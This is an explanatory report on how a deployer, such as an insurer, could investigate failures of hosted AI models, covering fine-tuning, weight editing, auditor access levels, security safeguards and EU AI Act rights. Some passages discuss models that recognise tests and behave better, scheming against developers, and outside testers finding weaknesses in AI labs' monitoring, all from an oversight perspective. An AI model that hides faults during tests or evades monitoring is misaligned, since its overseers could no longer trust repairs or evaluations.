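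This is promising, but Kane and colleagues did not measure how often the method raises false alarms or misses a fault. The best fraction also varied. In one experiment, the method needed 15% to 25% of the parameters of Gemma 3, an open model that tends to express distress in long conversations, while in another 5% was enough. The tester must also guess the fault beforehand, and a positive result doesn't reveal what triggers the fault. An insurer that already suspects handwriting is the trigger would learn more by editing receipts. It could use the method to check whether a repair had removed the tendency or only suppressed it, but a provider would first have to let customers set the fraction in its fine-tuning service.

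### Why a successful patch is not an explanation

The toy claims model shows how fine-tuning can stop a fault without removing its cause. Suppose the model has a third activation, which is 1.0 for a handwritten receipt and 0 for a typed one, and training gave this activation a weight of 3.0 towards `deny_request`. A handwritten receipt then raises the score for denial from −1.0 to 2.0.

The engineers fine-tune the model on a handwritten claim until a denial is as unlikely as it would be for a typed one. For simplicity, the training adjusts only the three weights for `deny_request`. Each step changes these weights in proportion to the activations, which are 1.0, 0.5 and 1.0, so in total the weights fall by 1.33, 0.67 and 1.33.

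| | Weights for `deny_request` | Denial if handwritten | Denial if typed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before | −1.0, 0.0, 3.0 | 28.3% | 1.9% |
| After fine-tuning | −2.33, −0.67, 1.67 | 1.9% | 0.4% |
| After setting the third weight to zero | −1.0, 0.0, 0.0 | 1.9% | 1.9% |

The wrong denials have stopped, but handwriting still adds 1.67 to the score for a denial. The model also denies typed claims about a fifth as often as before, which is a new fault if some of the earlier denials were correct. Adding typed claims with their old, correct decisions to the training would reduce this damage, but only for the kinds of claim that the engineers think to include.

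*Where Does a Weight-Editing Agent Help?* (Li, Cai and colleagues, 2026) reports similar problems in vision models. In one test, the researchers gave an undamaged model photographic negatives instead of normal images. Fine-tuning on 200 labelled images recovered 61% of the lost score, although the fault was in the images. Fine-tuning healthy image classifiers on 500 images lowered their accuracy by 1.9 to 13 percentage points. If the insurer's database were supplying expired policies, fine-tuning on the right decisions might likewise teach the model to ignore policy dates while leaving the database broken.

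*EvalRx* (Liu, Jin and colleagues, 2026) treats the repair and the explanation as separate results. Its program looks for patterns in a model's errors, proposes causes and tests them statistically. It then tries repairs, starting with those that need the fewest resources: rewriting the prompt, changing the software around the model, altering the model's internal computation, and fine-tuning. Average scores rose by 1.4 to 10.9 points in all 12 combinations of model family and input type. The hosted model Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite gained 16 points on a word-sorting task, so some repairs need no access to weights.

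The paper traces three repairs in detail. All three changed only the prompt or the surrounding software.

| Task | Correct before | Correct after | Cases fixed | Cases newly broken | Proposed cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading charts | 49.2% | 79.7% | 45 | 6 | Supported |
| Sorting words | 12.0% | 25.6% | 22 | 5 | Supported |
| Answering questions about audio | 43.0% | 60.2% | 30 | 8 | None supported |

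In the audio case, the model did better when the software made it check an answer before committing to it. Nobody knows why this repair worked, because the tests refuted one proposed cause and were inconclusive on two others. The evidence for causes labelled "supported" is also weaker than the label implies, because Liu and colleagues tested the causes on the same cases that had suggested them. They tested the repairs on new cases, so the gains are more trustworthy than the diagnoses.

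### What providers still offer

OpenAI is closing its self-service fine-tuning. On 7 May 2026, it stopped accepting organisations that had never fine-tuned a model. On 2 July it also excluded those that had not used a fine-tuned model in the previous 60 days, and from 6 January 2027 nobody will be able to start a new fine-tuning job. Existing fine-tuned models will run until OpenAI retires the models they are based on, which for GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 is 14 January 2027. A customer who fine-tunes one of those two in early January will be able to use it for little more than a week.

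OpenAI's fine-tuning service had already fallen behind its main models. A user in the forum thread *OpenAI is winding down the fine-tuning API and platform* complained that ordinary fine-tuning worked only with versions of GPT-4.1. An insurer whose assistant runs on GPT-6.1 Sol would therefore have been testing a different model if it had used the service.

Google still offered fine-tuning of Gemini through its cloud in May 2026, and Amazon's cloud offered it for Claude, according to the software company Tessl. A deployer should check which model versions these services cover before planning a test around them. Providers have a safety reason to be careful about fine-tuning access, since a customer can train a model towards bad behaviour as easily as away from it. They could still run a short diagnostic job themselves and return only the scores, without letting the customer deploy the fine-tuned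 model.

### What a copy of the weights adds

If a deployer has its own copy of a model's weights, no provider can change or retire that copy. OpenAI's policy is to give at least six months' notice before retiring a generally available model, unless safety or compliance requires less. It announced the retirement of GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 three months ahead.

The deployer can also fix the batch size, the software and the random seed, then rerun one failed claim a thousand times with a single change. If an open model reasons before answering, its reasoning is in plain text, so the engineers could swap in a typed receipt and keep the later steps unchanged. Hosted models' reasoning is encrypted, which prevents this. The insurer would still have to restore its own database and tools to their earlier state.

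With the weights, engineers can also calculate gradients. In the toy model, the gradient of the denial score with respect to the handwriting activation is 3.0, so raising that activation by 0.1 raises the score by 0.3. To check that the activation matters, the engineers can set it to zero during one run, which lowers the chance of a denial from 28.3% to 1.9%. They can then repair the model directly by setting the faulty weight to zero.

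A real model wouldn't have a single weight for handwriting. The activations that cause the fault might also help the model read handwritten dates, so removing them could cause worse mistakes.

### Searching for an unknown fault

In November 2026, Takehi and colleagues drew attention to *weight-space programming*, in which a general-purpose language model inspects a neural network's weights and edits them directly instead of training the network. Within weeks, other groups had tested whether AI agents could use it to find faults they had not been told about.

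Li and colleagues gave a Claude Opus 5.5 agent vision models with the kinds of faults that occur when someone moves a model to a new system. For example, some models received images with the colours in the wrong order, and others had weights stored in the wrong arrangement. In most rounds, the agent did not know whether anything was wrong. It could read all the weights and run the model up to 50 times, but could not train it or see the original. A repair counted if it recovered at least 80% of the lost score.

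| The agent's diagnosis | Models repaired |
|---|---|
| Correct | 115 of 124 |
| Partly correct | 8 of 25 |
| Wrong | 0 of 13 |

The agent also left all 21 undamaged models alone. The table suggests that repair is usually easy once the cause is known, but two details weaken the comparison. In 12 runs the agent declared a damaged model healthy and did not edit it, and these runs presumably make up nearly all of the wrong diagnoses. The agent could also try out edits before writing its diagnosis, so a successful repair may sometimes have led to the correct diagnosis rather than the reverse.

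All 12 misses occurred in models without a reliable record of their normal activations. When Li and colleagues supplied such a record for one of these models, the agent missed none of its faults. They advise anyone who has the original model to compare against it before using an agent. If the insurer's trouble began with an update, the provider could compare against the previous version.

They also found that a conventional script, written after the main experiments with knowledge of the faults, repaired 30 of 48 models, nearly as many as the agent's 33. On five new types of fault, however, the agent repaired all 15 models and the script repaired four. An agent is therefore most useful for unfamiliar faults, and what it learns can be added to a script for future repairs.

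Faro, Lopardo and colleagues (2026) made the search harder in *Bench the Weights*. They planted two or three bugs in each of 42 public networks, which had up to 230 million parameters and handled tasks such as language, images and audio. Undoing any one bug recovered less than 20% of the lost performance. Nineteen AI models, each working as an agent, had 25 minutes and 50 runs per network, and were not told that anyone had altered the networks.

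GPT-6.2 Astra recovered 80% of the lost performance on average, GPT-6.2 Sol recovered 49%, and most of the others recovered between 10% and 38%. Finding a bug was comparatively easy, and 13 of the 19 models did so in at least two thirds of their attempts. Models most often failed by making a correct edit, then undoing it when they saw no improvement. On nine of the networks, Gemini 4 Neon's average recovery rose from 25% to 83% when it had more runs and two hours to work.

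Faro and colleagues designed their bugs to mislead in this way, but faults can also overlap in practice, as they did at Anthropic in 2025. If the insurer had both an expired policy and a bad association, correcting the policy might leave the rejection rate almost unchanged. The engineers should keep that correction and continue looking for other faults.

### When predictions are enough

*Computation, not weight access* (Liu and Yang, 2026) directly tested what weights add to a diagnosis. Liu and Yang trained small networks to predict deaths among simulated patients with a type of brain haemorrhage, and planted an unusual relationship in some of them. In one case, the risk rose only when two invented laboratory values were both high. GPT-6 Astra had to explain each network using a calculator. In some runs the calculator held the network's weights, and in others it returned only the network's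 predictions.

| Task | With the weights | With predictions only |
|---|---|---|
| Found the planted relationship | 27 of 27 runs | 12 of 12 runs |
| Found the group of patients with biased predictions | 3 of 3 runs | 3 of 3 runs |
| False alarms on the unbiased network | 1 of 3 runs | 0 of 3 runs |

Access to the weights did not measurably improve diagnosis, but the ability to calculate mattered. Astra's results became unreliable at about 3,500 weights when it had the weights but no calculator. With the calculator, it handled the largest networks, which had 38,401 weights.

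Repair did require the weights, and it was the weakest part. Liu and Yang asked for a correction of 1.6 to the biased group's risk score, with no change for anyone else. With the calculator, Astra raised the group's score by about 1.49 but also changed other patients' scores by about 0.2 on average. A simple script did slightly better on both counts and took 0.2 seconds.

Predictions may be less useful to an insurer using a hosted model. These networks had at most 20 numerical inputs and returned an exact risk score every time, whereas claims are long documents and a hosted model may return only a word chosen partly at random. The experiment still supports trying many edited claims before paying for access to weights. If the provider returned logprobs for the decision, the insurer would be closer to the conditions under which predictions were enough.

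Weights aren't always necessary for a repair either. In *Weight-space programming and mechanistic interpretability for model editing in particle physics* (2026), agents edited a network to remove a flaw in how it used certain particles. They did better with more information about the flaw, but a simple alternative was to remove those particles from the data before it reached the network, which is the same kind of repair as typing up receipts.

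### How far these results apply to large models

Commercial models are probably thousands of times larger than any network in these repair experiments. The faults were also unusually tidy, since in nearly every case the researchers knew an edit that would fully restore the model. A bad association learned in training has no earlier, correct weights to restore, and it may involve a great many weights. Li and colleagues state that their results do not show that the agent can repair messier damage.

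Kane and colleagues came closer to the insurer's situation. They studied accidental faults in models of about 30 billion parameters, but only detected them and did not repair them. None of these experiments repaired an accidental fault in a large hosted model.

### What the weights leave out

A copy of the weights doesn't include the provider's routing, hidden instructions, safety filters, harness or training data. If one of the provider's filters blocked a claim about a suspicious fire, the insurer's copy might process the same claim normally. The engineers would have to infer from this that something else in the provider's system had intervened.

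The insurer would also need hardware and specialists. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at two bytes each, takes up 2,000 gigabytes. That would fill 25 chips with 80 gigabytes of memory each, leaving no space for the calculations. Kane and colleagues needed only two such chips for a model with 27 billion parameters, and a typical run took about an hour of chip time. An ordinary insurer could rent that much, but it would still need someone who knew which experiment to run.

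### Deploying an open-weight model instead

An insurer that wants the weights can choose a model whose developer publishes them. It could then use every method described here and keep the model for as long as policyholders can appeal. It could also use a hosted AI agent to help investigate. The attempts in *Bench the Weights* cost roughly $2.50 each on average, though the networks were much smaller.

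In exchange, the insurer takes on the provider's work. It has to secure the machines, install updates, build its own safety filters and have staff on call when the service fails at night. It can also cause its own serving faults, because the errors that Li and colleagues planted are ones that people make when they move a model between systems. The model may also be less capable. The four open-weight models in *Bench the Weights* recovered only 4% to 11% of the lost performance as debugging agents, although this is weak evidence of how well they would judge claims. The insurer should compare candidates on claims that its staff have reviewed, because a model that makes twice as many mistakes would be a poor choice even if every mistake were easy to explain.

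As a middle course, an organisation can pay a host to run an open-weight model and keep a copy of the same weights for investigations. If a claim fails at the host but succeeds on the copy, over many repeats with the same instructions and settings, the engineers should suspect the host. This comparison would have exposed many of the open-model services that gave different answers from the published weights. The copy needs to run only during an investigation, so it costs much less than serving every customer.

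### Why a failure on another model proves little

An insurer that stays with Claude or GPT might try to reproduce the model's failure on an open-weight model and investigate that model instead. If the open model also rejects handwritten claims, the engineers could study its activations and perhaps repair it. But this would explain only the open model's failure, because the hosted model might reject the same claims for a different reason.

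Models differ in their behaviour and in which problems repairs can fix. Gemma 3 expresses distress in long conversations, but comparable Qwen and OLMo models don't, according to research that Kane and colleagues cite. In *EvalRx*, repairs greatly improved a small Gemma model's answers to general questions about audio but didn't reduce its tendency to report sounds that weren't there. A Nemotron model showed the opposite pattern.

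If both models fail, the engineers have a reason to check what both received. If the scanning software turned a handwritten "2026" into "2020", both models might reject the claim because the receipt looks six years old. The scan could still be at fault if the open model approves the claim, since that model may have ignored the date. The engineers can find out whether the scan caused the hosted model's rejection by correcting the date and sending the claim to that model again, many times.

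## What outside auditors are given, and how access is kept secure

The insurer can't search a provider's training data or read its server records, but a few outsiders now can. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) reports that the company has begun to give "employee-like access" to a team from METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that six METR employees have workspace and company equipment at Anthropic and can use its internal tools.

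These *embedded evaluators* look for signs that a model could cause serious harm, not for the reason a customer's product failed. But people have argued for years about how much auditors should see and how providers can show it to them safely, and parts of that argument apply to the insurer too.

### Why auditors want more than inputs and outputs

Casper and colleagues argue that auditors with only black-box access will miss some faults and wrongly explain others. An auditor can try only a tiny share of a model's possible inputs, so a failure that needs an unusual input may stay hidden. The results also depend on which questions the auditor thinks of. A model can pass a simple statistical test for discrimination while its reasoning is still biased. A developer that knows the test questions can also correct those answers without removing the flaw.

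White-box access makes the search for failures more efficient. Gradients, for example, show which small changes to an input would push the model towards failure, and fine-tuning can bring out harmful abilities the model doesn't normally show. With outside-the-box access, an auditor can trace a problem to a dataset or a decision made during training. Casper and colleagues conclude that deeper access allows much more scrutiny, and that nobody can interpret an audit properly without knowing what access the auditors had.

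While lobbying the European Union over the draft AI Act in 2021, Google claimed that there would always be better ways to verify an AI system's performance than direct access to source code, such as auditing its inputs and outputs. Casper and colleagues call this claim unsubstantiated. Some later experiments partly support Google's claim. In Liu and Yang's tests on small medical networks, predictions alone revealed the planted faults as well as the weights did, and Karvonen, Ong and colleagues found that tools for reading activations didn't help to predict which edits would change an accidental fault. But the medical networks were far simpler than a language model, and the accidental faults had already been noticed, so neither experiment shows that an auditor can find an unknown fault in a large model without internal access.

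The insurer needs such a search less, because its customers have already found inputs that fail. The other problems affect it as much as they affect an auditor. It can't search the training data for the cause of a fault, and if it sends the provider 40 wrongly rejected claims, the provider could make the model handle those 40 correctly without removing the cause. The insurer should therefore withhold some of the wrongly rejected claims from the provider and use them to test the repair.

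### Three levels of access

Auditors often get little more than an ordinary customer does. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) reports that auditors typically receive black-box access, limited technical information and days rather than weeks to work. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, and the UK's AI Security Institute each had less than a week to evaluate Claude Sonnet 4.5.

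The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI is meant to improve this. Companies that sign it commit to giving outside evaluators "appropriate" access, which can mean best practice, the state of the art or "more innovative" processes. The code doesn't define any of these terms. Charnock and colleagues propose three levels of access that they believe correspond to them. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026), a paper from the defence think tank RUSI, adopts the same levels and describes them in more detail.

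| Level | Access to the model | Information | When it might be suitable | Term in the EU code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Inputs and outputs | Basic documentation | A minor update, or a model that poses little systemic risk | Best practice |
| AL2 | Some internal values, such as logprobs, and fine-tuning | Training methods, safety measures and test results | A significant jump in capabilities | State of the art |
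| AL3 | Weights, activations and gradients | Training data, design decisions and security architecture | A step change in capabilities, or a release that depends on the evaluation | More innovative |

Charnock and colleagues treat time as a separate part of access. The time allowed ranges from none before release, through less than a week, to more than 20 working days. With more time, evaluators can design their own tests, fix mistakes in them and rerun them, but the company has to assign staff to help and may have to delay a release.

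The researchers matched the levels to the code using their own interpretation, which they expect may change. The levels have a bigger problem as a guide to what a deployer needs, because they rise with the danger a model might pose. A minor update calls for only AL1, yet it is one of the main causes the insurer suspects. OpenAI expected its April 2025 update to GPT-4o to be subtle but had to withdraw it within days.

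The levels also leave out some of the most useful evidence. Hurel and colleagues list server configurations and hardware specifications as things an evaluator might see, but not a record of which server handled a particular request. In August 2025, an auditor with everything on that list would still have needed Anthropic's routing records to tell which claims had gone to the wrong servers.

Auditors and deployers both want access to a model after a newer version replaces it. Charnock and colleagues argue that evaluators should keep this access so that others can repeat the tests. The insurer needs the old version to rerun a claim when a customer appeals.

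### What evaluators see and what they can publish

Deeper access lets outsiders test systems that the public can't reach. In March 2026, METR reported that one of its employees had spent three weeks testing part of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems and had found several new weaknesses. In October, it reported a similar result at OpenAI, where a METR employee and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, had also spent three weeks testing the company's monitoring.

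The following month, METR published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to withhold information that could help other developers move faster. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk, and it could disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether any findings depended heavily on the missing material.

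These terms are much better than silent editing because readers know what kind of evidence they can't see. They still can't check how METR interpreted that evidence, which matters because METR says much of what was redacted had more than one plausible interpretation.

### Checkpoints and transcripts from training

Outside evaluators have usually tested the finished model shortly before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) gives several reasons why this is too late. A model can do damage while only the company's staff are using it, and the risk depends partly on the company's monitoring and procedures. A model may also recognise a test and behave better than usual. Apollo Research (2026) had argued in May that evaluators need white-box access to deal with this, because a model's written reasoning may not mention that it suspects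 a test.

The insurer can mostly ignore what happens inside the company before release. The exception is a model that can detect when it is being tested, because it could make a failed repair look successful.

Apollo Research's *We need 3rd party Training-Run Assessments* (2026) proposes that outsiders examine the later stages of training as well as the finished model. They would see *checkpoints* (copies of the model saved at intervals), transcripts of what the model did during training, the training tasks, the reward signals, the example answers and the developer's response to any warning signs. The purpose is to detect *scheming*, in which a model covertly works against its developer.

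An investigator could use the same records to explain a more ordinary fault. Suppose the provider has saved 64 checkpoints. Handwriting makes no difference to a claim in the first, but it raises the chance of a denial from 2% to 15% in the last. The investigator could run the insurer's claims, in handwritten and typed versions, through checkpoint 32. If handwriting makes no difference there, the fault arose later, and the next test is at checkpoint 48. About six tests would narrow the origin to the interval between two neighbouring checkpoints. The transcripts and rewards from that interval might then show that graders had favoured answers that treated untidy documents as suspicious.

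This search works only if the association appeared once and then persisted. If it came from an earlier stage of training, it would already be in the first checkpoint. But even a complete copy of the final weights wouldn't contain this history.

### What could leak

Hurel and colleagues set out the security risks of each kind of access after three workshops and consultations involving 39 experts. Google supported the project. The researchers call their ratings indicative, and some of the threats are hypothetical. The table gives their ratings for five of the risks. A dash means they considered the risk not applicable.

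| What the outsider can use | Theft of the model | Copying of methods | Accidental leak | Stolen login | Access that stays open too long |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Queries and outputs | Medium | Low | Low | Medium | Medium |
| Weights and activations, to read | High | Medium | High | Medium | – |
| Weights and activations, to change | Medium | – | Medium | Medium | High |
| System prompts and settings | – | – | Medium | Medium | Medium |
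| Training data | – | High | High | Medium | – |
| Test data and results | – | Medium | High | Medium | – |
| Servers and other infrastructure | Medium | Low | Medium | High | High |

The risk of theft is greatest where outsiders can read the weights. In February 2023, Meta gave its LLaMA model to approved researchers, and the weights ended up on the file-sharing network BitTorrent.

But the table puts weights and activations in the same row, although they carry very different risks. If the insurer asks for a probe's score on 80 versions of its claims, it receives 80 numbers, which nobody could use to rebuild a model. Refusing to share the scores because of the "high" rating would therefore not protect the provider from model theft.

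Hurel and colleagues consider the ability to change a model the most dangerous kind of access, because an intruder could alter the model's behaviour for every later user. The danger depends on which copy can be changed, since a steering experiment on a separate research copy doesn't affect other customers.

Trade secrets are at risk even if the weights are safe. Someone who learns how a company prepares its data and trains its models could build a similar model without copying anything. In the table, this risk is highest for training data, though a determined attacker can work out some design details from logits alone. Charnock and colleagues warn that evaluators who work for several AI companies may unintentionally carry know-how from one to another.

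Other customers' data matters more in a deployer's investigation than in most audits, though it is not one of the paper's risk categories. A provider's records contain requests from many companies, and the insurer's claims may have been processed in the same batch as another firm's medical records. AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than 100 signatories, asks for the same access as a provider's highly privileged employees, except to customers' sensitive data. Under those conditions, even METR's team might not be allowed to read the insurer's failed claims. The insurer could give permission for its own claims, and the investigator could compare them with other customers' requests using only labels such as the server group.

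Attackers can also gain access through an investigator. Hurel and colleagues describe how, in 2025, attackers stole login tokens from Drift, a chatbot that many companies had connected to their Salesforce accounts, and used them to take large amounts of customer data. An investigator with access to several providers would be a similarly attractive target. METR disclosed in August 2026 that attackers had stolen one of its API keys and later probed its public systems. The key worked only for public models, and METR believes that the attackers reached no sensitive information.

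According to the table, a stolen login does the most harm when it gives access to the provider's infrastructure, where all three of Anthropic's 2025 faults were. However, if an investigator wants to know which servers handled 80 requests, the provider can look that up and share the answer, so the investigator doesn't need to log in to the servers.

### Safeguards and what they cost

An auditor can use nearly every white-box method without being able to copy the model. Under what Casper and colleagues call *de facto white-box access*, the auditor runs programs on the model through an interface that doesn't let the weights out. In their comparison of techniques, this arrangement rules out only copying the weights.

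Providers can add further protection, but most safeguards make an investigation slower or narrower.

| Safeguard | What it protects against | What it may cost the investigation |
|---|---|---|
| Work on the provider's premises and equipment | Files leaving the building | The investigator may have to do without familiar tools |
| An isolated computing environment | Theft of weights or data | It takes time to set up, and an unexpected result may not be cleared for export |
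| Queries run by the provider's staff | Direct access of any kind | Each follow-up question has to wait, and the investigator has to trust the staff |
| Accounts that expire | Logins that someone steals or forgets | The fault may return after access has ended |
| Vetting of investigators | Spies and careless handling | Fewer people qualify, and the insurer may lose weeks |
| Access only to what the task requires | Unnecessary exposure of secrets | The investigator can look only where somebody already suspects a fault |

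Isolated environments are probably the best protection for work on activations. In a *secure enclave*, a sealed-off part of a computer, the provider could load its model and the investigator a probe, and only the probe's scores would come out. Charnock and colleagues point out that current enclaves need all parties to be online at the same time. Cryptographic methods that prove a calculation was done correctly without revealing its inputs may avoid this, but they are not yet efficient enough for very large models.

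If the provider's staff run the queries, the investigator can check their work with requests whose answers the investigator already knows. For example, the investigator could send 20 requests through Amazon's cloud and 20 directly to Anthropic, shuffle the identifiers, and ask Anthropic which route each one took. Wrong answers would reveal a problem, though correct ones wouldn't prove that the rest of the provider's records were accurate.

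Hurel and colleagues recommend that evaluators request only what their evaluation needs. That is sensible for an audit that follows a plan, but a diagnosis is harder to plan. An investigator might begin by examining the model's activations and end up examining the load balancer. Someone permitted to examine only one of Anthropic's three faults in 2025 would have explained only some of the failures. The investigator could begin with narrow access if the provider appointed someone who could approve access to a new kind of record within hours. Charnock and colleagues suggest a dedicated liaison, though their aim is to save the company's staff time.

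Hurel and colleagues include data destruction among their safeguards against theft, but confidentiality terms that require it could leave an insurer without the investigator's evidence if it faces an appeal months later. The provider could keep a sealed copy of the evidence on its own systems, and the investigator could keep a digital fingerprint of that copy to detect any changes.

### An investigator who works for the deployer

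An independent investigator could examine the provider's secrets on the insurer's behalf and report only the findings, so the insurer wouldn't need to see the secrets itself.

Some existing work comes close to this. In July 2026, METR described how outsiders could investigate an AI agent that had acted against people's intentions, including what access they might need and how they should share the results. It also published a short investigation of a hacking incident involving OpenAI's agents and the company Hugging Face. In its letter, the AI Evaluator Forum asks for embedded evaluators to examine significant incidents of real-world harm, but a few hundred wrongly rejected claims at one insurer might not qualify. None of these arrangements lets a deployer start an investigation.

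If one did, the insurer could send the investigator the identifiers of some wrong rejections and some correct decisions, and let them open the matching records. The investigator would first compare the provider's operating records for the two groups. If they found nothing, the provider could test the model's activations or search its training data. The provider would then have a few days to mark any secrets in the draft report.

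This arrangement would help with what *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) calls a mutual privacy problem, in which each side needs information that the other wants to keep private. The insurer wants to hide the claims it has set aside to test the repair, and the provider wants to hide how its servers work. An investigator could know both. The paper adds that an evaluator may need assurance that the information it receives is accurate. An investigator who reads the original records can give the insurer more assurance than a support desk that summarises them.

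The more specific the provider allows the findings to be, the more useful they are. If the auditors can report only that there was a serving fault and that the provider has repaired it, the engineers can at least stop searching their own database. If the auditors can also list the insurer's affected requests, staff can reopen those claims and pay the customers. The list would reveal nothing about the provider's chips or network, so the provider would have little reason to withhold it. If the provider redacts something, the auditors should state whether their conclusion depends on it, as METR was able to do.

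The insurer would have to accept some findings without seeing the evidence, but it could test many of them. After the repair, it could resend the claims it had kept back and see whether the wrong rejections had stopped. The public has no comparable way to test a conclusion about catastrophic risk. A repair could work even if the explanation for it was wrong, so the investigator should ask the provider to make one change at a time.

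### Who pays and who chooses

Providers currently choose their own evaluators and decide what those evaluators can see. OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors on 16 November 2026. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) considers the assessors credible partners but argues that the arrangement falls short of the employee-level access that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised in September.

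There is also no settled way to fund this work, as Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) acknowledges. Anthropic and the consulting firm Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years to build capacity for it. Accenture helps businesses deploy AI, so it may understand the insurer's problem better than a safety laboratory. But the AI Evaluator Forum's letter says evaluators should not have other significant business with the companies they examine, and a large consulting firm may find that hard to avoid.

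Nonprofit auditors can also have ties to AI companies. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) argues that it is not, because METR is too small and too close to the company, and because Anthropic can revoke whatever authority METR has. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, that it shares a building with some of them, and that AI companies have given it access to models and free usage.

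Such ties may affect what METR publishes, but they don't show that its findings are wrong, and its willingness to report weaknesses in Anthropic's monitoring counts in its favour. In its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, a pilot with several AI companies, METR admits to leaving out some unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor very relevant to its main assessment. It also tried not to invite comparisons between the companies. These are reasonable concessions for a first agreement, but an insurer deciding whether to change provider would want those comparisons.

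If the insurer chose and paid the investigator, the provider might suspect the investigator of looking for someone to blame, and small deployers couldn't afford the fee. If the provider chose and paid, the insurer might suspect the investigator of going easy on the provider. A shared fund would avoid much of this. Providers could finance it by adding 0.1% to every business customer's bill, or $1,000 a year for a customer that spends $1 million. A separate body would keep a list of vetted investigators and assign the next one available. The provider could object to an investigator on security grounds, but not because of an earlier unfavourable report. Investigators would be paid the same whatever they found, which meets the letter's condition that no reward should depend on the findings.

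Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that embedded evaluations may achieve little if companies give the findings little weight in their decisions. A deployer could use its contract to attach consequences to findings, or ask a court or regulator to order access where the law allows it.

### Whether investigators could serve thousands of deployers

METR's test of Anthropic's monitoring took one person three weeks. If a deployer's case took as long, a team of six could complete about 90 a year. If 5,000 deployers each had one unexplained failure a year, they would need about 330 investigators. At an assumed $300,000 each, the investigators would cost about $100 million a year, much less than the $400 million a year that Anthropic and Accenture together expect to invest. The constraint would be finding enough people with the right skills and clearance, and enough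 provider staff to help them.

Most deployers wouldn't need their own investigation, because a fault at the provider usually affects many customers. One investigation of the August 2025 routing error could have served everyone who used Claude Sonnet 4. An investigator who combined evidence from several customers could also find faults that none of them could detect alone. When the routing error was at its lowest level, the insurer would have had to review about 490,000 claims before and after the change to notice it, but a thousand deployers with similar error rates who pooled their evidence would have needed to review only about 490 each.

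An automatic service could deal with the simpler cases by letting deployers look up failed requests by identifier. The investigators would then spend part of their time checking the service. If it mislabelled 2% of requests, they would have a 98% chance of finding at least one mistake by comparing 200 randomly chosen answers with the original records. The insurer could rely on this service more than on one that only the provider had checked.

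This would leave faults that affect only a few deployers and don't appear in the operating records, such as a bad association with handwritten receipts. Investigators would probably have to take the most harmful cases first, so a hospital's case might come before an insurer's. Until its turn came, the insurer could send every handwritten claim to its staff.

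## Rights in law and in contracts

EU law gives a deployer no general right to learn why a hosted model failed, but it does give narrower rights, most of which depend on what the product does and who built it. In December 2026 the insurer would get more from data protection law and the rules for financial firms than from the EU's AI Act.

### Who counts as a deployer under the AI Act

The Act uses "provider" and "deployer" for roles relating to an *AI system*, meaning a finished product such as a claims assistant. The provider, or *system maker*, develops the system or has it developed, and sells it or puts it to use under its own name. The deployer, or *system user*, is any organisation that uses the system in its work. The provider of the underlying *general-purpose model* has separate duties.

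The insurer built its own assistant on a hosted model, so it is probably both system maker and system user. A smaller rival that buys a finished assistant from a software firm is only a system user, and the Act gives it far fewer rights.

Most of the relevant duties also apply only to *high-risk* systems. These are certain safety-related systems in regulated products (Annex I) and systems for listed uses in eight areas (Annex III), including recruitment, credit scoring and the pricing of life and health insurance. Claims handling is not in Annex III, so the insurer's assistant is probably not high-risk, even if a wrong rejection does serious harm. If the insurer used the same model to price health insurance, that system would be high-risk.

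| Article | Who owes what to whom | What a mere system user gets | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | The maker must build automatic logging into a high-risk system | A system that keeps logs | 2 December 2027 |
| 13 | The maker owes users instructions | The instructions | 2 December 2027 |
| 19 | The maker must keep the logs it controls | No right to see them | 2 December 2027 |
| 25(4) | The maker and its suppliers must agree in writing on information and access | Nothing | 2 December 2027 |
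| 26 | The user must keep the logs it controls and report problems | Duties only | 2 December 2027 |
| 53 and Annex XII | The model provider owes documentation to companies that build systems on the model | Nothing | 2 August 2025 |
| 73 | The maker must report serious incidents to the authorities | Nothing | 2 August 2026, on paper |
| 86 | The user owes an explanation to people affected by a decision | A duty only | 2 August 2026, on paper |

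The 2027 dates apply to Annex III. For Annex I products, the same duties begin on 2 August 2028, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Article 113*. These dates come from the Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since 27 July 2026. An independent guide, *Digital Omnibus on AI*, explains that the EU postponed the duties by 16 months for Annex III and 12 months for Annex I because technical standards and certifying bodies were not ready. The amendment did not reword the articles on logs and instructions, as the text in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows.

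The delay did not affect the chapter containing Articles 73 and 86, and the Future of Life Institute's *Article 73* gives 2 August 2026 as that article's starting date. But both articles concern high-risk systems, and the rules that define those systems don't apply until December 2027, so the articles presumably have little practical effect before then.

### Logs, instructions and model documentation

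Article 12 requires a level of logging that suits the system's purpose. It lists specific fields only for systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other biometric features. The maker of any other high-risk system has to work out whether to record the retrieved documents or the model version.

The maker and the user must each keep logs for at least six months, but only the logs "under their control". The European Commission's *Article 26* also requires the period to suit the system's purpose, and financial firms to keep the logs with the records that financial law already requires. Neither duty clearly covers the model provider's own server records, because the provider is usually neither the maker nor the user of the system. A regulator can demand the maker's logs under Article 21, but a customer can't.

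The instructions required by Article 13 are the main information a system user receives. They must state the expected accuracy, the known circumstances that could create risks, and how to collect and interpret the logs. This information helps the user detect a failure. If the instructions give an expected error rate of 2% and the user's staff find that 6% of decisions are wrong, the user can show that the system is not performing as described. But the user can't learn why it failed from the instructions, because they were written before the failure.

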